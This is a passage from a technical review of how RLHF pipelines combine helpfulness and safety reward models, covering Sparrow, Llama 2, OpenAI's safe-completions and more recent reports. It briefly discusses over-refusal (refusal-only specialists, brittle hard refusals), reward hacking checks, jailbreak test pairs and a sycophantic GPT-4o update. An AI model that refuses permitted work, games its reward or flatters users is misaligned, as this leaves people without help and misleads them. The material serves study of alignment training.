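The ranking also depends on the proportion of each type of label. If helpfulness labels made up more than two-thirds of the data, A would overtake B, and the ranking would match the helpfulness judges' exactly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind and supports it with an experiment in which the majority supplied ten times more data than the others. It also shows that preferences shared by everyone survive pooling. Merging is therefore much less likely to lose values that all the judges hold than values that only some were asked to apply.

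Borda count isn't necessarily a bad rule. B is arguably the best answer to the lock question. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, though critics say this rewards blandness. Developers can also choose a different rule without separating the models. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training losses that correspond to other voting rules.

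Comparisons also don't record how much each judge cares, which is a harder problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but seriously harms the students who need the money. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Separate models for the two income groups would reveal the disagreement, but would not measure how much each group had at stake.

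### Predicting a range of scores

The remedy proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues is to have the preference model predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and is trained with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides the judges should get a large $s$. Another version divides the range of scores into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each.

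The researchers trained both versions on the pooled HH-RLHF data. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Training data | Scoring method | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
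| Harmlessness only | Ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled | Ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled | Fixed levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Pooled | Fixed levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises a response if some of the judges would probably object to it. Ranking them by the mean was worse than using an ordinary score, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The distributions also revealed the hidden context. In the version that predicts a mean and standard deviation, the text of the conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness data and 77% on harmlessness data, but only 53% on the pooled data.

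Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly, but this requires knowing which standard each label followed. HH-RLHF records this, so separate models would have been a natural comparison, but the main results don't include it. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded the standard, for instance because raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

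Newer work suggests that a mean and standard deviation may be too crude to describe human ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings often split into clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average. Its model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often when raters disagreed more about a response. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the data as coming from several groups of raters, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and weights the groups according to the prompt.

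### Do pooled comparisons still cause problems?

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) repeated the basic comparison with 54 reward models. They trained each of six small language models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data, and on both, using three random seeds each time. The merged models, trained on both, often did worse than the better of the two specialists, each trained on one. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the merged models got 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

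That measure makes merging look worse than it is, because two specialists with opposite habits will get almost everything right between them. The results on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, show this clearly:

| Training data | Accuracy when the model should refuse | Accuracy when it should respond | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
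| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

One specialist nearly always favours answering and the other nearly always favours refusing, so neither can distinguish the two kinds of request. The merged model often can, but it is somewhat less accurate on each half. A developer with two specialists would still need a rule for which one to trust.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons most active in one specialist were also among the most active in the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Turning off the shared neurons in the merged model reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the merged model, the two specialists tended to push it in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, while the effect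 on helpfulness tasks was close to zero. This suggests that the two standards use the same neurons in conflicting ways, at least when the model is judging safety.

Competition for neurons may be less of a problem in larger models. The models in this study belong to the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues found fairly robust to the mixture. Greater size does not solve the problem of hidden context, because a larger model still cannot tell which standard the judge applied if neither the prompt nor the response reveals it.

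### Merging rule scores with fixed weights

A developer can also score responses on each rule separately and merge the scores with weights chosen before reinforcement learning. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases these weights on the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values. Entropy is zero when every rating is the same and highest when all possible ratings occur equally often. Another approach is to average the parameters of several trained reward models.

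They had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often it agreed with human preferences. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to predict all ten ratings and combined its outputs using the weights

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

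where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and τ, set to 2 by default, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is fairly gentle. On a five-point scale, a rule with maximum entropy would still get about 45% of the weight of a rule with zero entropy.

The theoretical argument considers what would happen if the weights were learned from preference labels instead. Let $z$ be +1 if response A is the better one and −1 if B is, let $\Delta_k$ be rule $k$'s rating of A minus its rating of B, and let $G$ be the weighted sum of these differences. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is

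$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = -z\,\sigma(-zG)\,\Delta_k$$

If a rule's ratings are unrelated to which response is better, positive and negative terms roughly cancel across the dataset, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

This justifies giving little weight to uninformative rules, but high entropy doesn't make a rule uninformative. A rule that spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and always rated the better response higher would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy, yet ENCORE would penalise it. The case for using entropy therefore rests on the correlations, which come from only ten rules.

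Li and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench's safety tasks, using two different starting models:

| Reward model | Accuracy, first starting model | Accuracy, second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Ten rules, random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 86.0% | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

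ENCORE came first both times. With the first starting model, most of its lead over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The comparison with the single-score models is harder to interpret because those models learned from preference labels, while the ten-rule models learned from a larger model's ratings. ENCORE's advantage over the single-score models may come from the richer labels as much as from scoring the rules separately. The tests measure only the reward models' accuracy on safety, so they don't show whether a policy trained on ENCORE's reward would be safer or less helpful.

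### What merging gains

A merged model is simpler to run and validate. The developer can check one set of scores against held-out comparisons, whereas using separate models means checking each one and the formula that combines them.

Merging preferences before training also lets judges make the trade-offs case by case. A judge choosing between two complete answers can treat brevity as important in a reply about opening hours and unimportant in one about a tenancy dispute. A fixed weight on brevity can't adjust to the question, and writing a rule for every such case would be impractical.

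But the developer gets this benefit only by asking for overall judgements. In Anthropic's two projects, each label followed a single standard, so the balance depended partly on how many labels of each kind went into the pool. Harmlessness accounted for 57% of the comparisons in *Constitutional AI* because the researchers had more prompts of that kind, which is hardly a better way to set the balance than choosing a weight by hand. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness for Llama 2. Developers who prefer to merge can still record the standard and an anonymous rater code with every label, which would let them train separate models from the same data later.

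## How have developers used separate preference models during training?

DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have each published a training method that scores helpfulness and safety with separate models. DeepMind added the scores, Meta switched between them and OpenAI multiplied them. None of the three papers compares its rule for using the scores with the other two, so the results are mostly evidence about each training method as a whole.

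### Adding normalised scores

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Raters did two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, each rater received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had.

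The first task supplied the data for a Bradley-Terry preference model. The second supplied the data for a rule model, which reads a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed it. During reinforcement learning, each of Sparrow's replies earned

$$R = \tilde{R}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - (\beta T + \gamma \cdot \text{invalid})$$

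A tilde marks a score that the researchers normalised by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Here $n$ is the number of rules, $T$ is the reply's length in tokens, β is a small constant that encourages brevity, and γ is a large penalty for a reply in the wrong format.

Normalising stops the different ranges of the two kinds of score from setting the balance between them, but it also lets their effective weights change during training. Suppose Sparrow breaks a certain rule in 20% of its replies, and the rule model detects every breach with certainty. Each breach then lowers the normalised score for that rule by 2.5. If training cuts breaches to 1% of replies, the standard deviation shrinks, and each remaining breach lowers the score by about 10. The penalty has quadrupled without the developer choosing to change it, though the increase may be welcome for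 a safety rule.

Glaese and colleagues trained two preference models for Sparrow, one on all the comparisons and the other only on replies without search evidence. Using both improved performance. They hoped that more data would let them train a single preference model, so they seem to have treated the split as a stopgap.

The researchers also tested the effect of the rule score, with search and reranking turned off. After training on the preference score alone, raters chose the chatbot's replies much more often than the original prompted model's, but the chatbot also broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding either the rule score or adversarial conversations to the training reduced violations. Adding both gave the lowest violation rate and kept most of the gain in rater preference. Bai and colleagues had also shifted their policy's balance by changing the mix of prompts, so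 developers can use the training prompts as well as the reward formula to adjust a model's behavior.

This ablation shows that the preference score didn't cover the rules, but not that the rules needed a separate model, because DeepMind never trained a single reward model on both kinds of judgement for comparison.

The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. It did not get better at following the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. One suggested cause is that the researchers had collected fewer ratings for these rules. Another is that many raters in the preference task had never seen the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them. The preference model would then reward some of the behaviour that the rule model penalises, and the two scores would partly cancel when added together.

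For the version that raters liked best, DeepMind used the scores a second time, after training. Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar{R}_{\text{pref}}\big) \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set. The first factor is the estimated probability of beating an average reply. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. The logarithm of this formula is a log-sigmoid term plus an average of log-probabilities, which makes it a close relative of the transformation that Wang and colleagues later used in training.

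The product penalizes a single broken rule only mildly. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the 23rd, the second factor is still 0.82, because the exponent spreads the penalty over all the rules. If that reply has an 80% chance of beating an average reply, it scores 0.66. It therefore outranks a reply that follows every rule but has only a 60% chance of beating an average reply, which scores 0.60. Without the exponent, the first reply would score 0.008.

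### Switching between two scores

Meta instead trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, for Llama 2, a family of openly released models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) cite the conflict Bai and colleagues had found between the two aims. They argue that a single reward model would have to learn both which response is better and how to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, and that training two models makes the job easier. Annotators compared responses under separate guidelines for each aim, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

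The two models didn't learn from entirely separate data. Meta trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mix. This small share especially helped when both responses were safe, which was the case in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons. The helpfulness model also learned from some safety data. Meta then tested both models on held-out comparisons of each kind:

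| Reward model | Safety data, all pairs | Safety data, clearest pairs | Helpfulness data, all pairs | Helpfulness data, clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

The clearest pairs are those in which the annotator marked one response as "significantly better". Each model did best on its own kind of data, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety, while the safety model was 7 points behind on helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tension between helpfulness and safety. A third model trained on all the data would be the obvious test, but the comparison doesn't include one. Given how well the helpfulness model judged safety, such a model might have come close to both separate models.

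To combine the scores, Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses and used

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta converted the result back to an unbounded scale with the inverse of the sigmoid, normalised it, and subtracted a KL penalty. The training program uses the tag to select the standard that applies, so no model has to infer it from the prompt.

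On tagged prompts, the reward ignores helpfulness, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.99 gets a higher reward than a careful, useful answer with a score of 0.95. On other prompts, the safety score affects the reward only when it is below 0.15. Raising a very helpful answer's safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 can lift its reward from 0.14 to 0.95, but further increases have no effect, so training doesn't encourage the policy to be safer than the threshold requires.

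Meta chose a threshold of 0.15, which produces few false alarms. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. The tag helps with some of the others, because training uses the safety score for tagged prompts whatever its value. Unsafe responses to innocent-looking prompts are more likely to be missed.

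The rule can also reward an answer below the safety threshold more than one above it, because it compares scores from different models. Suppose a prompt has no tag, and the policy writes a dangerous answer that earns its safety score of 0.12 and a harmless but useless one that earns its helpfulness score of 0.05. Training would then favour the dangerous answer. This happens only when the safe answer is very poor.

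Meta used this formula in the PPO stage. It trained the first few versions of the chatbot using only rejection sampling, which means sampling several answers, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. To check for reward hacking, the researchers also scored the chatbot with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no sign that these scores were diverging from those of Meta's own reward models. They suspected that collecting new comparisons as the policy changed had helped, but did not credit the use of separate models for helpfulness and safety.

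### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI developed its method for GPT-5 because it was dissatisfied with refusals. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this was. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one request for details of a circuit for igniting fireworks, but refused another request for the same details because its wording sounded more suspicious.

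The new method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that clearly or severely violates OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Minor or borderline violations get intermediate scores. The reward can't be negative, so no answer can get a lower reward than a fully unsafe one.

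However, a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 earns 0, the same as the dangerous answer, so the product alone doesn't reward the policy for refusing. The definition of helpfulness fixes this by giving a high score to answers that do what the user asked, and also to answers that serve the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. If such a refusal scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it earns 0.7 instead of 0.

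Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores is softer than a constraint, because it trades one aim against the other at intermediate scores. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 for a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on how the safety model grades borderline answers. Other methods do treat safety as a constraint and adjust the penalty during training.

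To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Their architecture and other training data were the same. An automatic grader judged their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by an average of more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

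Some of that rise follows from the grading scale. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark for helpfulness, while an answer with useful alternatives can get a 3, and the safe-completion reward deliberately encourages such alternatives. The human evaluation is therefore more persuasive. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

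| Comparison | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the automatic grader rated the two versions equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. The safe-completion version did worse only on malicious requests about illicit activity, where it gave slightly more unsafe answers, though the researchers found that its failures tended to be less severe.

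This supports safe-completion training as a whole, and the human results make it unlikely that the finding is an artefact of OpenAI's own grader. It provides little evidence about whether multiplying the two reward scores helped, because the two versions differed in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion version learned from different examples, which taught it to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. The refusal version also had no score for indirect helpfulness. Testing the effect of multiplication would take another run with the same examples and the same two reward models, but with the scores combined by a sum or a threshold instead.

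OpenAI's shorter web article on the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the method as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards, which OpenAI had developed to manage the same trade-off in GPT-4. Rule-Based Rewards broke the safety policy into clauses and gave feedback on each, much as Sparrow's rule model did.

### Three answers under three rules

The differences are easiest to see on one prompt. Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to clear a blocked drain. One answer suggests mixing two cleaning products, which would give off toxic gas. Another suggests a plunger and, failing that, a plumber. A third recommends a strong acid with a brief warning. The table gives them invented scores and applies a simplified version of each rule:

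| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Threshold, no safety tag | Threshold, safety tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cleaners | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plunger | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Acid | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.285 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The plunger answer gets the highest reward under the sum and the product. The acid answer gets the highest reward under the threshold rule if nobody tagged the prompt, and a question about drains looks harmless, so it may well be untagged. The acid answer's safety score of 0.30 is poor but above the threshold, so the rule uses only its helpfulness score. Raising the threshold to 0.35 would put the plunger answer first.

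The sum and the product also require similar safety scores for the acid answer to win, above 0.55 under the sum and above about 0.57 under the product. They can disagree when scores are extreme. An answer with perfect helpfulness and zero safety gets a sum of 1, which beats 0.95 for a mediocre answer with scores of 0.45 and 0.5. Under the product, the mediocre answer wins, 0.225 to 0.

Sparrow's actual formula might not have put the plunger answer first, because it normalised the scores. The acid answer scores 0.35 higher than the plunger answer on helpfulness and 0.60 lower on safety. If safety scores varied more than about 1.7 times as widely as helpfulness scores across the training data, normalising would shrink the safety gap enough to put the acid answer first. The ranking of the three answers would then depend on how the policy had answered other questions.

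### What several models cost

Each additional preference model also takes up memory. Sparrow's training loop needed five large models at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, two preference models and the rule model. Five separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

DeepMind avoided storing a full copy of each model by fine-tuning only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. The lower 64 stayed the same in every model, so the program could store them once and attach a different set of top layers for each job. Five models therefore needed 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers instead of 400, or a little over a third of the memory for weights. However, each model can adapt only through its top layers, and a weakness in the shared layers could affect all of them.

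A prompt for the rule model begins with the conversation and ends with the question of whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, so the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for each rule. With a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 30 tokens for each question, checking 23 rules requires processing 1,690 tokens instead of 23,690. Using one network this way for Koren's proposal of a score for every principle in a constitution seems to need much less computation than using a separate network for each principle, although a single network could make related mistakes on many principles.

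Under Meta's rule, a program could instead save computation by skipping the helpfulness model when the prompt is tagged or the response's safety score falls below the threshold. In both cases, the rule uses only the safety score.

Labels also cost money, and some are unpleasant to produce. DeepMind limited how often raters had to work on upsetting rules. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but only 284 for the one against sexual aggression. Each separate standard needs enough data, and the most important standards may be the hardest to collect data for.

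### How reward mixtures looked by 2026

Recent technical reports describe more kinds of signal, but often only one model of general preferences. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. Nvidia trained it on helpfulness comparisons and synthetic safety examples. This is merging in the sense described in the previous section, though the model's output is still called "helpfulness".

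Developers then add other preferences by adjusting that model's score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds a length correction and a conciseness bonus that depends on quality, so that the policy can't get the bonus with short, bad answers. It also has the reward model compare every pair of responses to a prompt. With 16 responses, that would mean 120 comparisons, each with written reasoning, so scoring can take a lot of compute even with one model.

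*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines an off-the-shelf reward model with a length penalty, using 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. The penalty lowers an overlong response's score only if that score is positive. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so whether the penalty applies to an overlong response may depend on an arbitrary constant, though the rule looks like a sensible way to avoid penalizing a bad response twice.

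*GLM-5* (2026) describes the most varied mixture. It divides the aims of general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, and draws on three types of reward:

| Type of reward | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Limited to what a program can check |
| Outcome reward models | Consistent scores, efficient training | Easier to hack |
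| Generative reward models | Harder to hack | Scores vary more |

The report argues that blending the three offsets the weaknesses of each, but it gives no weights or formula for the blend. The formula matters because a new signal can weaken an existing safeguard. OpenAI found this in 2025, when a GPT-4o update with an added reward from user ratings was sycophantic. *GLM-5* calls correctness a prerequisite for everything else, which suggests a threshold more than a sum, but the reward may not be computed that way.

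Some developers avoid part of the problem by training on different rewards at different times. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with tasks that a program can verify, moves on to software engineering, and ends with RLHF. However, *GLM-5* reports that training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, and adds a final stage in which the model learns from saved earlier versions of itself.

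*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and combines policies instead of rewards. DeepSeek first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reward signals. It then trained a single student model to imitate more than ten of them, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek also gave up conventional reward models that output a single score. The policy itself judges responses against written rubrics, and training improves its judging along with its answers. This saves the memory for a separate judge, but the policy's blind spots may carry over into its own reward.

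Imitating so many specialists again increases the demand for computing resources, this time on a larger scale, because each specialist may have more than a trillion parameters. DeepSeek keeps the specialists in central storage and loads them when needed. It also saves the output of each specialist's last internal layer instead of its probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For the larger model, this reduces storage from about 128,000 numbers per token to about 7,000.

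Combining policies looks like an escape from choosing an aggregation rule, but the mathematics leads back to a familiar one. Suppose each specialist had reached the exact optimum for its reward $r_i$, from the same starting model and with the same KL penalty. If the weights add up to 1, the student that minimises the sum above has the odds

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} &= \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(A)}{\pi_i(B)}\right)^{w_i} \\
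&= \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{\sum_i w_i (r_{i,A} - r_{i,B})/\beta}
\end{aligned}$$

Training on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced the same odds. Real specialists don't meet those conditions, and DeepSeek's mostly cover different subjects, so usually only one is relevant to a given prompt. But if a developer trained one specialist for helpfulness and another for safety, the two would favor different responses to the same prompts, and the weights $w_i$ would have to determine the tradeoff, much as they do in a weighted sum of rewards.

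## Do several preference models beat one in direct comparison?

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compares training the same policy against separate preference models and against a merged reward model, and the separate models did better. It used smaller models than DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which did not run this comparison. Later experiments, in which a language model judges answers against written criteria, more often favour a single overall score.

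### One preference model per principle

Williams had a fine-tuned model write two responses to each prompt from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then chose between them on one principle at a time, with instructions to ignore every other quality. There were twelve principles, although the paper's list has thirteen entries. They included factuality, toxicity, empathy, conciseness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Williams trained one preference model per principle, combined their scores with an aggregation rule, and used PPO to fine-tune the policy on the combined score.

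The policies were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of GPT-2. Most of the preference models were LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared language model. On GPT-2 they worked as well as full models, and they took no more memory during reinforcement learning than a single preference model.

The baseline followed *Constitutional AI*, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and one preference model for all the verdicts.

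Crowdworkers then talked to two Llama 2 policies at once, picking the better reply or declaring a tie at each turn. Over 4,238 choices, they preferred the policy trained with separate preference models by a large margin. Conversations averaged 5.2 turns, so the choices came from roughly 800 conversations, and choices within a conversation are not independent. GPT-4-Turbo judged single replies to HH-RLHF prompts and also favoured policies trained with separate preference models. Its preference for them was very strong when the policy was GPT-2-medium, the smallest, and weaker when the policy was larger.

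GPT-4-Turbo seems to have rated the separate models more favourably than people did, so the human result is safer to rely on. GPT-4-Turbo could not declare a tie, and its win rate for Llama 2 about equalled the crowdworkers' wins and ties combined. If it had split the close cases evenly, its win rate would have equalled the wins plus half the ties. Williams, however, takes the match as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a reasonable stand-in for people.

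A second human experiment, with 4,281 choices, used GPT-2-medium preference models to train Llama 2 7B. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained with a single preference model based on Llama 2. GPT-2-medium has about a twentieth of Llama 2 7B's parameters, so even twelve copies would have fewer parameters in total than the single Llama 2 preference model.

### What might explain Williams's result

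Several preference models can help even if they all learn the same preference, because their errors partly cancel. Williams therefore designed a control with twelve preference models trained on the baseline's general labels and combined by the same rules. This is the right control because it keeps the number of models but removes the split into principles. However, the written results compare the per-principle models only with the single model, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the split.

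The labels also differed, since judging each response pair on twelve principles takes twelve verdicts, while the baseline needs one. Pooling verdicts based on different principles dilutes them, which may also have weakened the baseline. A single model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall verdicts might have been a stronger baseline.

Williams also checked how often the preference models agreed with human choices in the HH-RLHF test set. Every aggregation rule tested beat the single preference model, and the combined GPT-2-medium models were slightly more accurate than a single Llama 2 7B model. The weighted sum had an advantage because Williams fitted its weights to human preference data with logistic regression. But fitted weights can't be the main reason the combined models did better, since rules without them did equally well.

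Williams tried seven rules for combining the models' scores: a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, a low quantile, the median, a geometric mean, and an average with a penalty for disagreement between the models. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting GPT-2-medium policies, the differences were no larger than noise.

This result is surprising because a minimum and a sum can easily disagree. One possible reason is that the scores for some of the principles correlate fairly strongly. If one response beats another on all twelve scores, a minimum, a median and a sum with positive weights will all rank it higher. The rules can only disagree when the scores conflict, and a small policy may not be able to exploit those cases. I would not expect the same result for two preferences that conflict as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness.

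Sycophancy correlated only weakly with the other principles, and its preference model was the only one to receive a negative weight in the logistic regression, which means that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A merged model trained on the same labels would have learned this preference without making it visible. With separate models, a developer can see the negative weight and set it to zero or make it positive. Williams found that doing so slightly lowers agreement with the human labels, but argues that it may bring the policy closer to what developers want.

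The shrinking gain matters most for anyone training a model today, because GPT-2 dates from 2019, the largest policy had 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from a model that is now far behind the frontier. Williams suggests that the method may help less at frontier scale, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models handle a mixture of standards better. The trend is only suggestive, though, because the policies came from three model families and differed in more than size.

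### Denser feedback as a rival explanation

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also compares separate reward models with a single one. Its method both splits the reward by type of error and gives rewards during the response instead of only at the end.

Their first experiment changed only the timing. The task was to make GPT-2 large less toxic, and the reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector with scores from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy received $1 - P(y)$ at the end of the text $y$, where $P$ is the toxicity score. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity which that sentence caused. If $y_{\le j}$ is the text up to sentence $j$, the sentence rewards add up to

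$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[P(y_{\le j-1}) - P(y_{\le j})\big] = P(y_{\le 0}) - P(y)$$

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the total differs from the end-of-text reward only by a constant. Without discounting, both versions therefore rank texts the same way. The sentence rewards only add information about where the toxic part is.

The average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent and reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. Toxicity was the only criterion, so these gains did not come from splitting criteria.

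The second experiment also changed the criteria. A small language model, T5-large, answered questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors, and missing information, and Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of these three categories. The relevance model scored every clause-sized segment, the factuality model scored every sentence, and the completeness model scored only the full answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores. For comparison, the same annotators ranked pairs of answers by overall quality, and Wu and colleagues trained a single reward model on those rankings. Each kind of labelling took about six minutes per question.

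People then compared the trained policies on 200 questions. They judged the policy with three reward models more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. The policies were much closer in overall quality, with the three-model policy judged better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. Its lead of 61 wins to 49 could easily be due to chance.

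The overall comparison is also the least favourable to separate models, because the single reward model was trained on that kind of judgement. Yet it predicted the annotators' overall preference in only 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its comparisons. Annotators also agreed more often on specific errors than on overall quality. This supports the idea that narrow questions produce better preference models, at least when the answers are long and contain several kinds of error.

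But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from narrow questions and how much from denser rewards. The relevant controls would be three reward models that score only the finished answer, and one overall reward model that scores every sentence. The dense rewards also changed the objective, unlike in the toxicity experiment, where they cancelled out. The factuality model gave +1 for each sentence it classified as correct, so two correct sentences received twice the reward of one.

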